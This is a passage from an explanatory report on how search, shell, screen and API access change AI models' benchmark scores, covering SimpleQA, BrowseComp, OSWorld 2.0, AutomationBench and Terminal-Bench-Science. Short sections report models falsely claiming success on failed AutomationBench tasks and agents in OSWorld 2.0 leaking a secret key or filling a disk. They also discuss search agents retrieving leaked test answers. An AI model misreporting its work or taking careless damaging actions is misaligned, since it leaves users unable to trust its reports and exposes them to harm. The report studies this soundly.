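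Newer models have memorised more, but they still miss many facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, without web access, GPT-4o correctly answered 44% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, GPT-5's reasoning model 55%, and the smallest GPT-5 model 11%. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), GPT-4o with browsing had already scored close to the maximum on this test. Browsing therefore probably added 40 points or more to GPT-4o's score, and it put GPT-4o well ahead of GPT-5 without web access.

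Leading models still had gaps in their factual knowledge in mid-2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a closed-book test of factual questions on 41 topics, scored as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Opus 5 scored 0.49. Since the two shares cannot add up to more than 1, it answered at most about 75% of the questions correctly and got the rest wrong or declined to answer. It gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also more wrong ones.

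The gain also depends on how well a model searches. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small models a DuckDuckGo search tool for French trivia questions. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 47% to 79%, while the older Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 51% to 63%. A likely reason is that Qwen was better trained to use tools and write search queries.

### Facts newer than the training data

Models cannot memorise events that happen after their training. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the training cutoffs of the models they tested, such as footballers' clubs, company officers and warnings on drug labels. They asked the models to judge claims containing either the old or the new value. Without search, the models scored between 46% and 58%, when guessing would get about half right.

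Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, rose from 55.7% to 97.5% with OpenAI's own search tool. These percentages exclude cases where a model declined to give a verdict, which happened much more often without search. Luna's number of correct verdicts rose from 192 to 432.

The gain from search also depends on the question format. When Walters and colleagues asked Luna open questions, such as which club a player belongs to, guessing rarely worked. Luna got 24 of 103 answers right without search (23.3%) and 188 of 201 with it (93.5%). This gain of about 70 percentage points compares with 42 on claims, for the same model and set of facts.

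*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025. Each question included a "not enough information" option, which counted as incorrect. The models could choose whether to search.

| Model | Without search | With search | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% | 46 points |
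| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% | 59 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% | 27 points |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 42% | 3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% | 7 points |

Mistral Small gained little because it used its search tool on only 39 of 191 questions. It got 38 of those right. Claude 3.5 Haiku's low score is harder to interpret, because its answers went through an extra formatting step that may have turned some of them into "not enough information", and the experiment had no reliable record of when the model searched.

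Questions that require reasoning about changing facts are harder. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines such questions from three existing tests. One of the tests, SealQA, consists of questions that experts revised until leading models failed them. The table gives results for six of the 13 models tested.

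| Model | Without search | With search | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.2 points |

The percentages imply that there were 144 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points. The gains for the top four models are much larger than that, while those for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-8B could be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B are similar in size and scored about the same without search, but Qwen3.8-27B gained more than ten times as much from it.

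The choice of search tool also affected scores. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with third-party search tools than with OpenAI's built-in one, whereas Qwen3.8-27B scored about the same with two tools. A reported gain from search therefore applies to the specific model and search tool tested.

### Long chains of clues

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test models on questions that a few searches cannot answer. Its writers created each of the 1,266 questions by starting from an answer and adding clues that lead to it. One question asks for the name of a school and gives clues about a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. An answer is quick to check, but finding it may mean looking through many schools.

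*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that, to keep the questions difficult, the question writers confirmed, among other checks, that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that human testers solved 29.2% of the questions within two hours, and that 86.4% of those answers matched the official ones.

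At launch, GPT-4o scored close to zero even with browsing. The reasoning model o1 scored almost 10% without browsing, and Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained specifically for persistent browsing, scored 51.5%. Because o1 and Deep Research are different models, the difference between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of browsing. The results show that browsing added almost nothing on these questions for a model that could not plan a long search.

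Recent BrowseComp scores are far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic let Opus 5 run code as well as browse, and accuracy rose as the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens per question. Ten copies of a pre-release version of Opus 5, working together on each question, reached 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best result for a single copy. Neither company published a score without browsing for these models, so how much of these scores depends on browsing is unknown.

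Results for other 2026 models suggest that memory now contributes a good deal to BrowseComp scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six of them without tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp without tools, and tools added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%, and tools added 49.4 points. With tools, the two models scored within about 3 points of each other.

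The no-tools score still understates what memory contributes, because a model can also use its knowledge to decide what to search for. In the school example, a model that can already name several plausible schools doesn't have to find candidates first and only has to check each one. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query had first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved material. Dividing a score between memory and search is therefore somewhat artificial.

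The same study included 335 new questions designed to reduce the role of memory. Each depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a software vulnerability, a sports result or an earthquake. The 11 models tested scored below 2% without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with them, so almost all of the score with tools came from searching. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on these questions, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp in the same harness.

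A large difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions is unlikely, because a separate group of people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, taking about the same time on each. However, recent, obscure pages may be harder for an agent's search tool to find than for a person. The models often finished BrowseComp questions after a few searches, as if confirming a guess, but rarely did so on the new questions, which supports the explanation based on memory.

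### False claims and citations

Long answers contain many claims, and a model can get most of them right while inventing a few. The GPT-5 system card measures this with and without browsing. It uses prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or about specific people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. Another OpenAI model, o3, lists the claims in each answer and uses its own browsing tool to check them. OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give these shares of false claims for GPT-5's reasoning model:

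| Type of prompt | Without browsing | With browsing | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 36% |
| People, places and other specific things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 43% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |

The gains are at most 2.7 percentage points because the model made few errors to begin with. But they still leave biographies with only about a quarter as many errors. Biographies probably benefit most because they consist largely of dates, places and job titles, which are easy to look up and easy to misremember. The test counts only the claims the model makes, so an answer that leaves out important facts can still score well.

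Models are much worse at citing sources when they can't look them up. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* reports that, without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong in a test on scientific literature, about half as many as GPT-4o. A model working from memory has to reconstruct the title, author and year, and can easily produce a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist.

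Search lets a model link to a page it has found, but the page may not support the answer. Walters and colleagues called a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer. When every model received the same search results, the share of graded answers with an unfaithful citation ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B.

These bad citations can still help the reader. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers contradicted those answers, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. A user who opened the links would have caught most of the outdated answers. Accuracy scores do not measure this benefit, which depends on users opening the links.

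### How search makes answers worse

Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, retrieval corrected GPT-3's wrong answers to 17% of the questions and made its right answers wrong on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases but only 14% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, so poor retrieval caused most of the new errors.

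One remedy is to search only when the model is unlikely to know the answer. Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each type of question and used retrieval only for subjects below it. The best version, which also used background passages written by GPT-3, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Skipping unnecessary retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by as much as half.

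Modern search agents can choose among many pages, but this exposes them to more conflicting information. To investigate the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hu and colleagues reran the models with only the pages needed to answer the question. If a model then succeeded, they ran it again with those pages mixed in with the other search results. If it failed with the mixture, the other results had distracted it.

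Distraction by misleading pages was the main cause of failure, ahead of failing to find the right pages. Old pages can mislead a model, but so can recent and accurate ones. For a question about the record number of Album of the Year wins, a new page may say that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists. Producers and sound engineers can also win the award, so the overall record may belong to someone else. A model that always relies on the newest page gets this question wrong, but it can do well on tests in which nearly all the misleading pages are old. Hu and colleagues found that such tests make the task look easier than it is.

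*LiveBrowseComp* also reports a more extreme test, in which models searched a fixed set of documents after researchers had removed every page that supported the correct answer. Average performance fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models could have kept their original guesses when the search found nothing useful, but they usually did not.

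This is close to a worst case, because many of the remaining documents looked relevant and the real web usually contains the evidence somewhere. Some of the drop may also reflect caution, since a model may withhold a correct guess if it finds no support for it. But even with the supporting pages available, the four models analysed used a page's evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

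Walters and colleagues compared letting models search with giving them the right page. They asked three models to judge 50 claims that each named an athlete's former club as the current one. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the claims.

| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results to explore | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
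| Correct page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Search helped Gemma but made Qwen3-8B much worse. Qwen probably did well without evidence more because it was cautious than because it knew the answers, since declining to judge a claim also avoids accepting it. Still, that caution would have served a user better than the errors Qwen made after searching. Putting the correct page in the prompt removed nearly all the errors for Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, which means much of their difficulty was in finding and opening the page.

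Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and commercial products also commonly rely on search snippets instead of opening pages. With OpenAI's search tool, GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

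Across all the models given the same search results, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Part of this difference may come from the models, since Qwen3-8B, the least accurate on open questions, also answered without opening a page most often. The subject also matters. For athletes, 72% of the result lists had the current club in a snippet and 70% had the old one, so a model that read only snippets often saw both. For changes to drug labels, only 8% of the lists had the new text in a snippet, so a model usually had to open the page to find it.

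Models sometimes answer wrongly even after reading the right page. Walters and colleagues also gave three models a prompt that stated an athlete's old club and included a Wikipedia page naming the new one, and measured how strongly each layer of the neural network favoured each club. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the page had still influenced some of the later layers, which favoured the new club, but the layers just before the answer favoured the old one. In another experiment, repeating the full question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures, which suggests that models sometimes lose track of the question while reading.

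Unnecessary searches add cost and delay, and give a model more chances to be misled. They were rare in two of the products that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, which searched on only 2 of 200 questions about well-known facts. All five models answered those questions from memory with at least 98.5% accuracy. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions. They decided partly from the wording, since 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". On the questions without such a cue, both models' scores fell from about 0.84 to 0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly and penalises failing to search.

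## How much do computer use and other working environments add?

Code and search help a model produce a better answer. In an action-only task, the model instead has to change something in a system, such as submitting an expense claim or rescheduling a meeting. Models usually do this through a screen, a shell or a programming interface.

### Screens, shells and programming interfaces

Computer use follows the usual cycle of tool calls. Each call is an action, such as clicking at given coordinates or typing text, and the harness returns a new screenshot after a short pause. This works with almost any software that people can use, but it is slow, and the screen can change between the screenshot and the click.

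With shell access, the model writes text commands and reads the text they print. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares shell and screen use on a request to delete a video from an Android phone. An agent using the screen took seven steps, including opening the Files app, finding the right folder, searching for the video and confirming the deletion. An agent using the shell took three steps: listing the folder, deleting the file and listing the folder again to check.

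A programming interface, or API, is a set of requests that an application accepts from other programs. To rename a meeting, for example, an agent sends the calendar service the meeting's identifier and the new title. The agent doesn't have to interpret a screen, but it has to find the right request, and some applications have no request for what the user wants.

### Benchmarks of practical work

Three benchmarks from 2026 cover these three kinds of access. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, covers screen use. It has 108 tasks on a Linux desktop, along with 31 imitation websites such as an email service and a bank. One task is to file a travel expense claim. The agent has to read the reimbursement guidelines, match receipts in an inbox to charges on a bank statement, and find the employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what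 the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another model.

A grader checks the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met, while the strict pass rate counts only tasks where all of them are met. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original. On the new tasks, its strict pass rate was 20.6%, the highest in June 2026, and its partial score was 54.8%.

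Agents usually failed because they lost track of the task. They forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or skipped the final check. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates the programming interfaces of 47 business applications, with about 500 types of request. The agent has one tool that searches the documentation for requests by keyword and another that sends a request. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary with both identifiers in a chat channel.

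The AutomationBench grader checks only the final contents of the applications, including any unwanted changes, and gives no partial credit. An agent therefore can't pass by emailing everyone in the company to reach the right person. The best model in April 2026, Opus 4.7, scored 9.9%. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 97% of a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, so sending requests was not the main difficulty. The benchmark's own tasks add irrelevant records, similar names and business rules that override the obvious choice.

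Terminal-Bench-Science, which a Stanford-led team from the Terminal-Bench project released in August 2026, is the benchmark for shell access. The team selected its 70 tasks from 920 proposals. The tasks come from scientists' own research and include reconstructing images, calibrating sensors and fitting models to data. The agent works at a command line and saves its results in files, which hidden tests check. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0% of the tasks. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier set of 89 more general command-line tasks. Leading models found these easier, but still scored below 65% when the set appeared.

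### The choice of baseline

Every task in OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench requires the model to act in a working environment, so a model without access to one scores zero. Terminal-Bench-Science is less clear-cut, because a model without access could still write a proof for a person to save to a file. Most of its tasks, however, start from data that the model has to read and process.

If a model scores zero without access to the environment, removing access loses the whole score, and that loss grows as the model improves. A rising score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't by itself show that tools have become more useful relative to the alternatives.

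The alternative to giving a model access is often a person who does the task by hand with the model's written advice. A fair test would give the same tasks to agents with access, people with a model's advice, and people on their own. None of the three benchmarks includes this comparison, but their results give some idea of what it might show.

Shepard and Salimans wrote hints for each task to confirm that it was solvable. The hints named the requests to send and gave clues about their contents, but not the actual values. Small models such as Haiku scored about 80% to 100% with hints, while Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the benchmark without them. Following good instructions is evidently much easier than working out what to do, and a person could probably follow them too.

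However, the hints relied on knowledge of where everything was. A model without access would have to guess, and models often guess wrong even when they can look. A common failure on AutomationBench was assuming that data was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Advice written in advance would contain many such mistakes.

A person could instead describe the screen to the model after every step. The model would then have nearly as much information as an agent and should succeed about as often, but the person would spend a lot of time. Opus 4.8 took an average of 190 steps per OSWorld 2.0 task when it performed one action at a time. At half a minute per step, the person would spend an average of 95 minutes per task, about as long as a skilled person needs to do the median task without help.

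Suppose a finished task is worth W and the chance of success is p either way. Let a be the cost of running the agent, w the cost of an hour of the person's time and H the number of hours the person spends. Ignoring the small cost of the advice, the forgone value is

F = (pW − a) − (pW − wH) = wH − a.

The task is worth the same whether a person or the agent does it, so refusing access costs only the person's time minus the price of the agent. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best configuration, so for a task that takes a person 1.6 hours, access saves money only if the person's time costs more than $45 an hour. For GPT-5.5, at about $25.50 per task, the threshold is $16 an hour.

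Even this favours the agent, because p is not the same for a person as for the agent. Two people completed every OSWorld 2.0 task while XLANG Lab was checking it, whereas the best agent completed about a fifth. For someone who already knows the software, the right baseline in June 2026 was well above the agent's score. Zero is a better baseline for people who could not do the task even with advice, and for the many small jobs nobody has time to do.

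Using a baseline of zero also counts every failure as harmless. On AutomationBench, Opus 4.7 wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%, so someone has to check the work. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* also caused damage. One uploaded a software project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of free disk space, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. A model that can only write advice can't directly cause this kind of damage, so access can have negative value on some tasks.

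Newer models seem to do less damage. OpenAI tested models on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, so failure rates in ordinary use should be lower. The failure rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and 2.4% for its September successor, GPT-6 Astra. It fell from 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

### How scores have risen

Scores on all three benchmarks rose quickly during 2026. The table uses figures from Anthropic for the Claude models and from OpenAI for the GPT models.

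| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 → 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 17.1% → 31.4% | 18.1% → 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 24.7% → 52.6% | 22.4% → 64.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict pass rate | 36.1% → 41.7% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 72.9% → 77.9% | 65.7% → 72.6% (offline tasks only) |

The best AutomationBench score rose from 9.9% in April to 41.4% in September. Progress on OSWorld 2.0 was slower. Fable 5.1's gain of 5.6 points in the strict pass rate amounts to about six tasks. The Claude scores can't be compared directly with the 20.6% from June, because Anthropic used a later release of the tasks with corrections to their set-up and grading.

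Anthropic's safeguards affect some of these comparisons. Both Fable models scored zero on any OSWorld 2.0 task that the safeguards interrupted. On AutomationBench, Fable 5 also scored zero on interrupted tasks, but another Claude model took over those tasks from Fable 5.1, so some of the 14-point rise may come from this difference in how interruptions were handled.

On a newer leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, GPT-6 Astra ranks first with 68.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, with 63.3%. Fable 5.1 scores 40% there, compared with 52.6% in Anthropic's figures. The two sources differ by no more than about 3 points for Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the much larger difference for Fable 5.1 is probably not just noise, but its cause is unclear. Even on the leaderboard's figures, the score nearly doubled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

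The newer models scored higher without costing much more to run. According to Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra scored three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, and running the whole benchmark cost $4,997 with Astra and about $4,220 with Sol. Opus 5.5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 5 and cost 30% less.

Task selection probably exaggerates the rise on Terminal-Bench-Science. Reviewers used Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge difficulty and rejected tasks that leading models already solved easily, so the final set contains an unusually large share of tasks that those two models fail. A new model with different strengths would score higher on it than they do, even if it were no better overall.

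Models' strengths differ a lot. On AutomationBench, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Shepard and Salimans also made their tasks harder whenever models solved them easily, but they used models from before April. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra existed then, so the 23-point rise between those two is better evidence of progress than the 42-point rise on Terminal-Bench-Science.

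Models made no clear progress on Toolathlon, a similar benchmark with 108 tasks and more than 600 tools across 32 applications. Anthropic reports 79.9% for Opus 4.8, 80.6% for Opus 5 and 77.8% for Fable 5.1. The tasks are easier for these models, though Opus 5 failed 13% of them in all three of its attempts. Opus 4.8 could already complete most of the tasks that the other two could.

Some recent work is much larger in scale than these benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a form that a computer can check. In practice, a model can only do this if it can run the proof checker repeatedly and fix the errors the checker finds.

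### Screen, shell or programming interface?

Comparing interfaces properly requires the same model and the same tasks, and AutomationBench comes close to this. Shepard and Salimans, who work at the automation company Zapier, gave models three sets of tools for the same work. The first was the standard set, with which a model searches for raw API requests. The second replaced those requests with simpler actions that Zapier had defined for its own products. The third contained only the Zapier actions that the task required.

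| Tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search among raw API requests | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Search among Zapier actions | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the necessary Zapier actions | 14.3% | 3.8% |

Gemini's score rose by half from the first set to the third, a gain of only 4.7 points. The simpler actions alone account for 3.2 of those points. The third set also gives away part of the solution by showing which applications matter. Gemini still failed more than 85% of the tasks with the best tools, so a better interface removed only a small part of the difficulty.

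On OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab compared sending one action per step with sending several. Sending several raised the strict pass rate from 18.5% to 20.6% for Opus 4.8 and from 13.9% to 18.2% for Opus 4.7. These gains amount to about two and five tasks, so chance could explain them. The time savings are clearer, since the number of steps fell by almost half for both models. Fewer steps also give the screen fewer chances to change unexpectedly.

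Gu and colleagues compared agents that use a phone's screen with agents that use its shell on two sets of phone tasks. The shell agents had no phone-specific training but received a long prompt on how Android works. Running Opus 4.7, Anthropic's coding harness Claude Code completed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld and 51.9% of those in the harder MobileWorld. The best screen agent that the researchers could run, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 69.3% and 43.2%.

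The agents ran on different models, although Gu and colleagues describe the interface as the only intended difference. Opus 4.7 is a leading commercial model, and GUI-Owl is a much smaller one trained for phone screens. MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model that also used the shell, scored 55.2% and 16.8%, well below GUI-Owl. The results show that a shell can be enough for most phone tasks, but not how much Opus 4.7 would gain or lose by switching to the screen.

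Some tasks require the screen. Gu and colleagues worked out shell solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks. Most of the rest involve looking at or recording something, such as copying the details of a receipt from a photo. Going by their percentages, GUI-Owl completed about 12 of the 16 MobileWorld tasks that have no shell solution. If every task had gone to the better-suited interface, with Opus 4.7 in the shell and GUI-Owl on the screen, the combined score would have been about 62% on MobileWorld and 78% on AndroidWorld, higher in both cases than either agent scored alone.

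Shell agents do better on some other tasks. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 task templates that are awkward on a phone screen, such as deleting every file of one type or finding out who sent a text during yesterday's meetings. Shell agents completed 61% to 69% of these tasks and screen agents 22% to 33%. MiniMax M2.7 scored 66.7%, twice GUI-Owl's score, so the advantage does not depend on the strongest model. But the researchers chose the tasks for being awkward on a screen, so readers can infer little from the result about how often people need to do such tasks.

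*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) argues for using the shell with business software too. It tested agents on ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, which companies use for IT support, software development and general administration. The agents could call each platform's API from a command line or use a ready-made set of tools for the platform. The study didn't modify these tools, so it compares the shell with what a company could install today, not with the best tools someone could build.

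Many agents mix interfaces when they can. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, API requests or file operations, although the benchmark is about using a screen. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on such operations and 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 was less likely than Opus 4.7 to score zero on a task (19% against 31%), but it did worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen. MiniMax M3 switched back and forth more between the two approaches, and 45% of its runs scored zero. This doesn't establish that the switching caused the failures, since a weaker model may both switch more and fail more. An OSWorld score measures what a model can do with a whole desktop, including its command line, and overstates what it could do with a mouse alone.

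The form of the information also matters. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the text of old US Treasury bulletins and the ability to run code, the model answered 67.1% of a set of hard questions about the bulletins. Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, answered 57.9% when the company Databricks gave it images of the pages. The two tests used different harnesses, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

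### When a tool suits the model

An interface that helps one model may not help another. SWE-agent, a coding harness from 2024, was built on the idea that language models, like people, need tools designed for them. It gave models special commands for viewing and editing files in place of an ordinary shell. A later version, mini-swe-agent, dropped these commands and used only the shell, because newer models could manage without them.

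Gu and colleagues tested this on AndroidWorld by giving shell agents four extra tools, to query databases and to read, write and find files. The tools added convenience but no new access, because an agent could already do all of these things with shell commands.

| Harness | Model | Shell only | With four tools | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.8% | 71.8% | 0.0 |
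| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5% | 70.7% | +1.2 |
| mini-swe-agent | MiniMax M2.7 | 57.2% | 58.3% | +1.1 |
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.7% | 61.5% | +11.8 |
| Terminus-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 59.8% | +0.9 |
| Terminus-2 | MiniMax M2.7 | 55.2% | 55.2% | 0.0 |
| Terminus-2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 63.2% | +14.3 |

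Only GPT-5.3 Codex gained much from the tools, and its costs also fell by 23% to 28%. One reason is that Codex often mishandled characters such as quotation marks, which need special treatment in shell commands. The tools handled these characters automatically. With the tools, Codex gave up too early in 12% of its failures, down from 26%.

Gu and colleagues conclude that extra tools help weaker models and not stronger ones, but their table only partly supports this. With the shell alone, MiniMax M2.7 scored nearly as low as Codex, yet extra tools raised its score by at most 1.1 points. The tools seem to have fixed a particular problem that Codex had, and a model's overall score does not show whether it has that problem.

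For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the choice of harness mattered more than the four tools. With the shell alone, the model scored 10.6 points higher in mini-swe-agent than in Terminus-2, while the other two models scored about the same in both. R&D World reports that Opus 4.8's score on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, also rose, from 74.6% to 82.7%, when Anthropic switched from Terminus-2 to mini-swe-agent.

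Newer models do not always adapt better to unfamiliar tools. *Better Models*, by the software developer Ronacher (2026), describes a problem with the file-editing tool in Pi, a coding harness. The tool takes a list of edits, each with the old text and its replacement. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that do not exist, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase", and Pi rejected those calls. Older Claude models did not do this, nor did the OpenAI coding models that Ronacher tested. In the calls that Ronacher inspected, the text of the edit was correct and only the format was wrong.

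The error appeared only in some long sessions. Ronacher could not reproduce it with a simple request to edit a file. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the input halved that rate. Pi prompts the model to retry after a rejected call, so the main effect is probably extra time and tokens.

Ronacher suspects the cause is training with Claude Code, whose editing tool has a simpler format with one optional extra field. Claude Code also ignores unknown fields and repairs many other small errors. If Anthropic trains models in a similar harness, a call with an invented field still completes the task and earns a reward, so training never discourages inventing fields. The model may also have learned to expect an optional field at the end of an edit, and so make one up when the tool has none.

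This explanation is plausible but untested, because Anthropic has not published how it trains models with Claude Code. It fits Anthropic's report that Claude handles the standard tools from its training more reliably than custom ones. The errors disappeared when Ronacher turned on Anthropic's strict mode, in which software blocks any token that would break the tool's declared format.

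## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

An error in the score with tools or the score without them distorts the measured gain. Some errors make a tool look more useful than it is, for example when a model finds the answers to a test online. Others hide part of the benefit, for example when a safety filter stops a run that was going well.

### Answers found online

Most tests are public, so a model that searches the web may find a question with its official answer. Copying that answer raises the score with tools but not the score without them, so the whole increase counts as a gain from tools. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

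Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often such contamination happens in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions.

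On HLE, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Because only 3.4% of the questions were contaminated, that drop lowers the overall score by about half a point, whereas access to search had roughly tripled it.

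Half a point is probably an underestimate, because other sites also carry test answers. When the team limited the search to pages dated before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. Some of the drop may come from losing useful pages rather than leaked answers, and the date filter was incomplete.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers on any site. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source search agent, on six sets of medical questions and had another model judge whether the retrieved text revealed the answer.

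| Test | Without search | With search | Tool gain (points) | Questions with a leaked answer | Gain on leaked questions (points of total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 34 of 1,273 | 0.2 |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 42 of 544 | 0.4 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 507 of 2,089 | 5.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 23 of 2,450 | 0.4 |
| HLE (medical) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 3 of 149 | 1.7 |
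| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 9 of 298 | 0.5 |

The last column is a rough estimate from the published counts. On MedMCQA, the agent got 481 of the 507 leaked questions right. At its average accuracy without search, it would have got about 367 right, and the difference of 114 is 5.4% of the whole test. This estimate attributes all of search's effect on those questions to the leaks. If ordinary searching would have raised accuracy on them to 85%, the agent's score on the other questions, the leaks added only 2.4 points.

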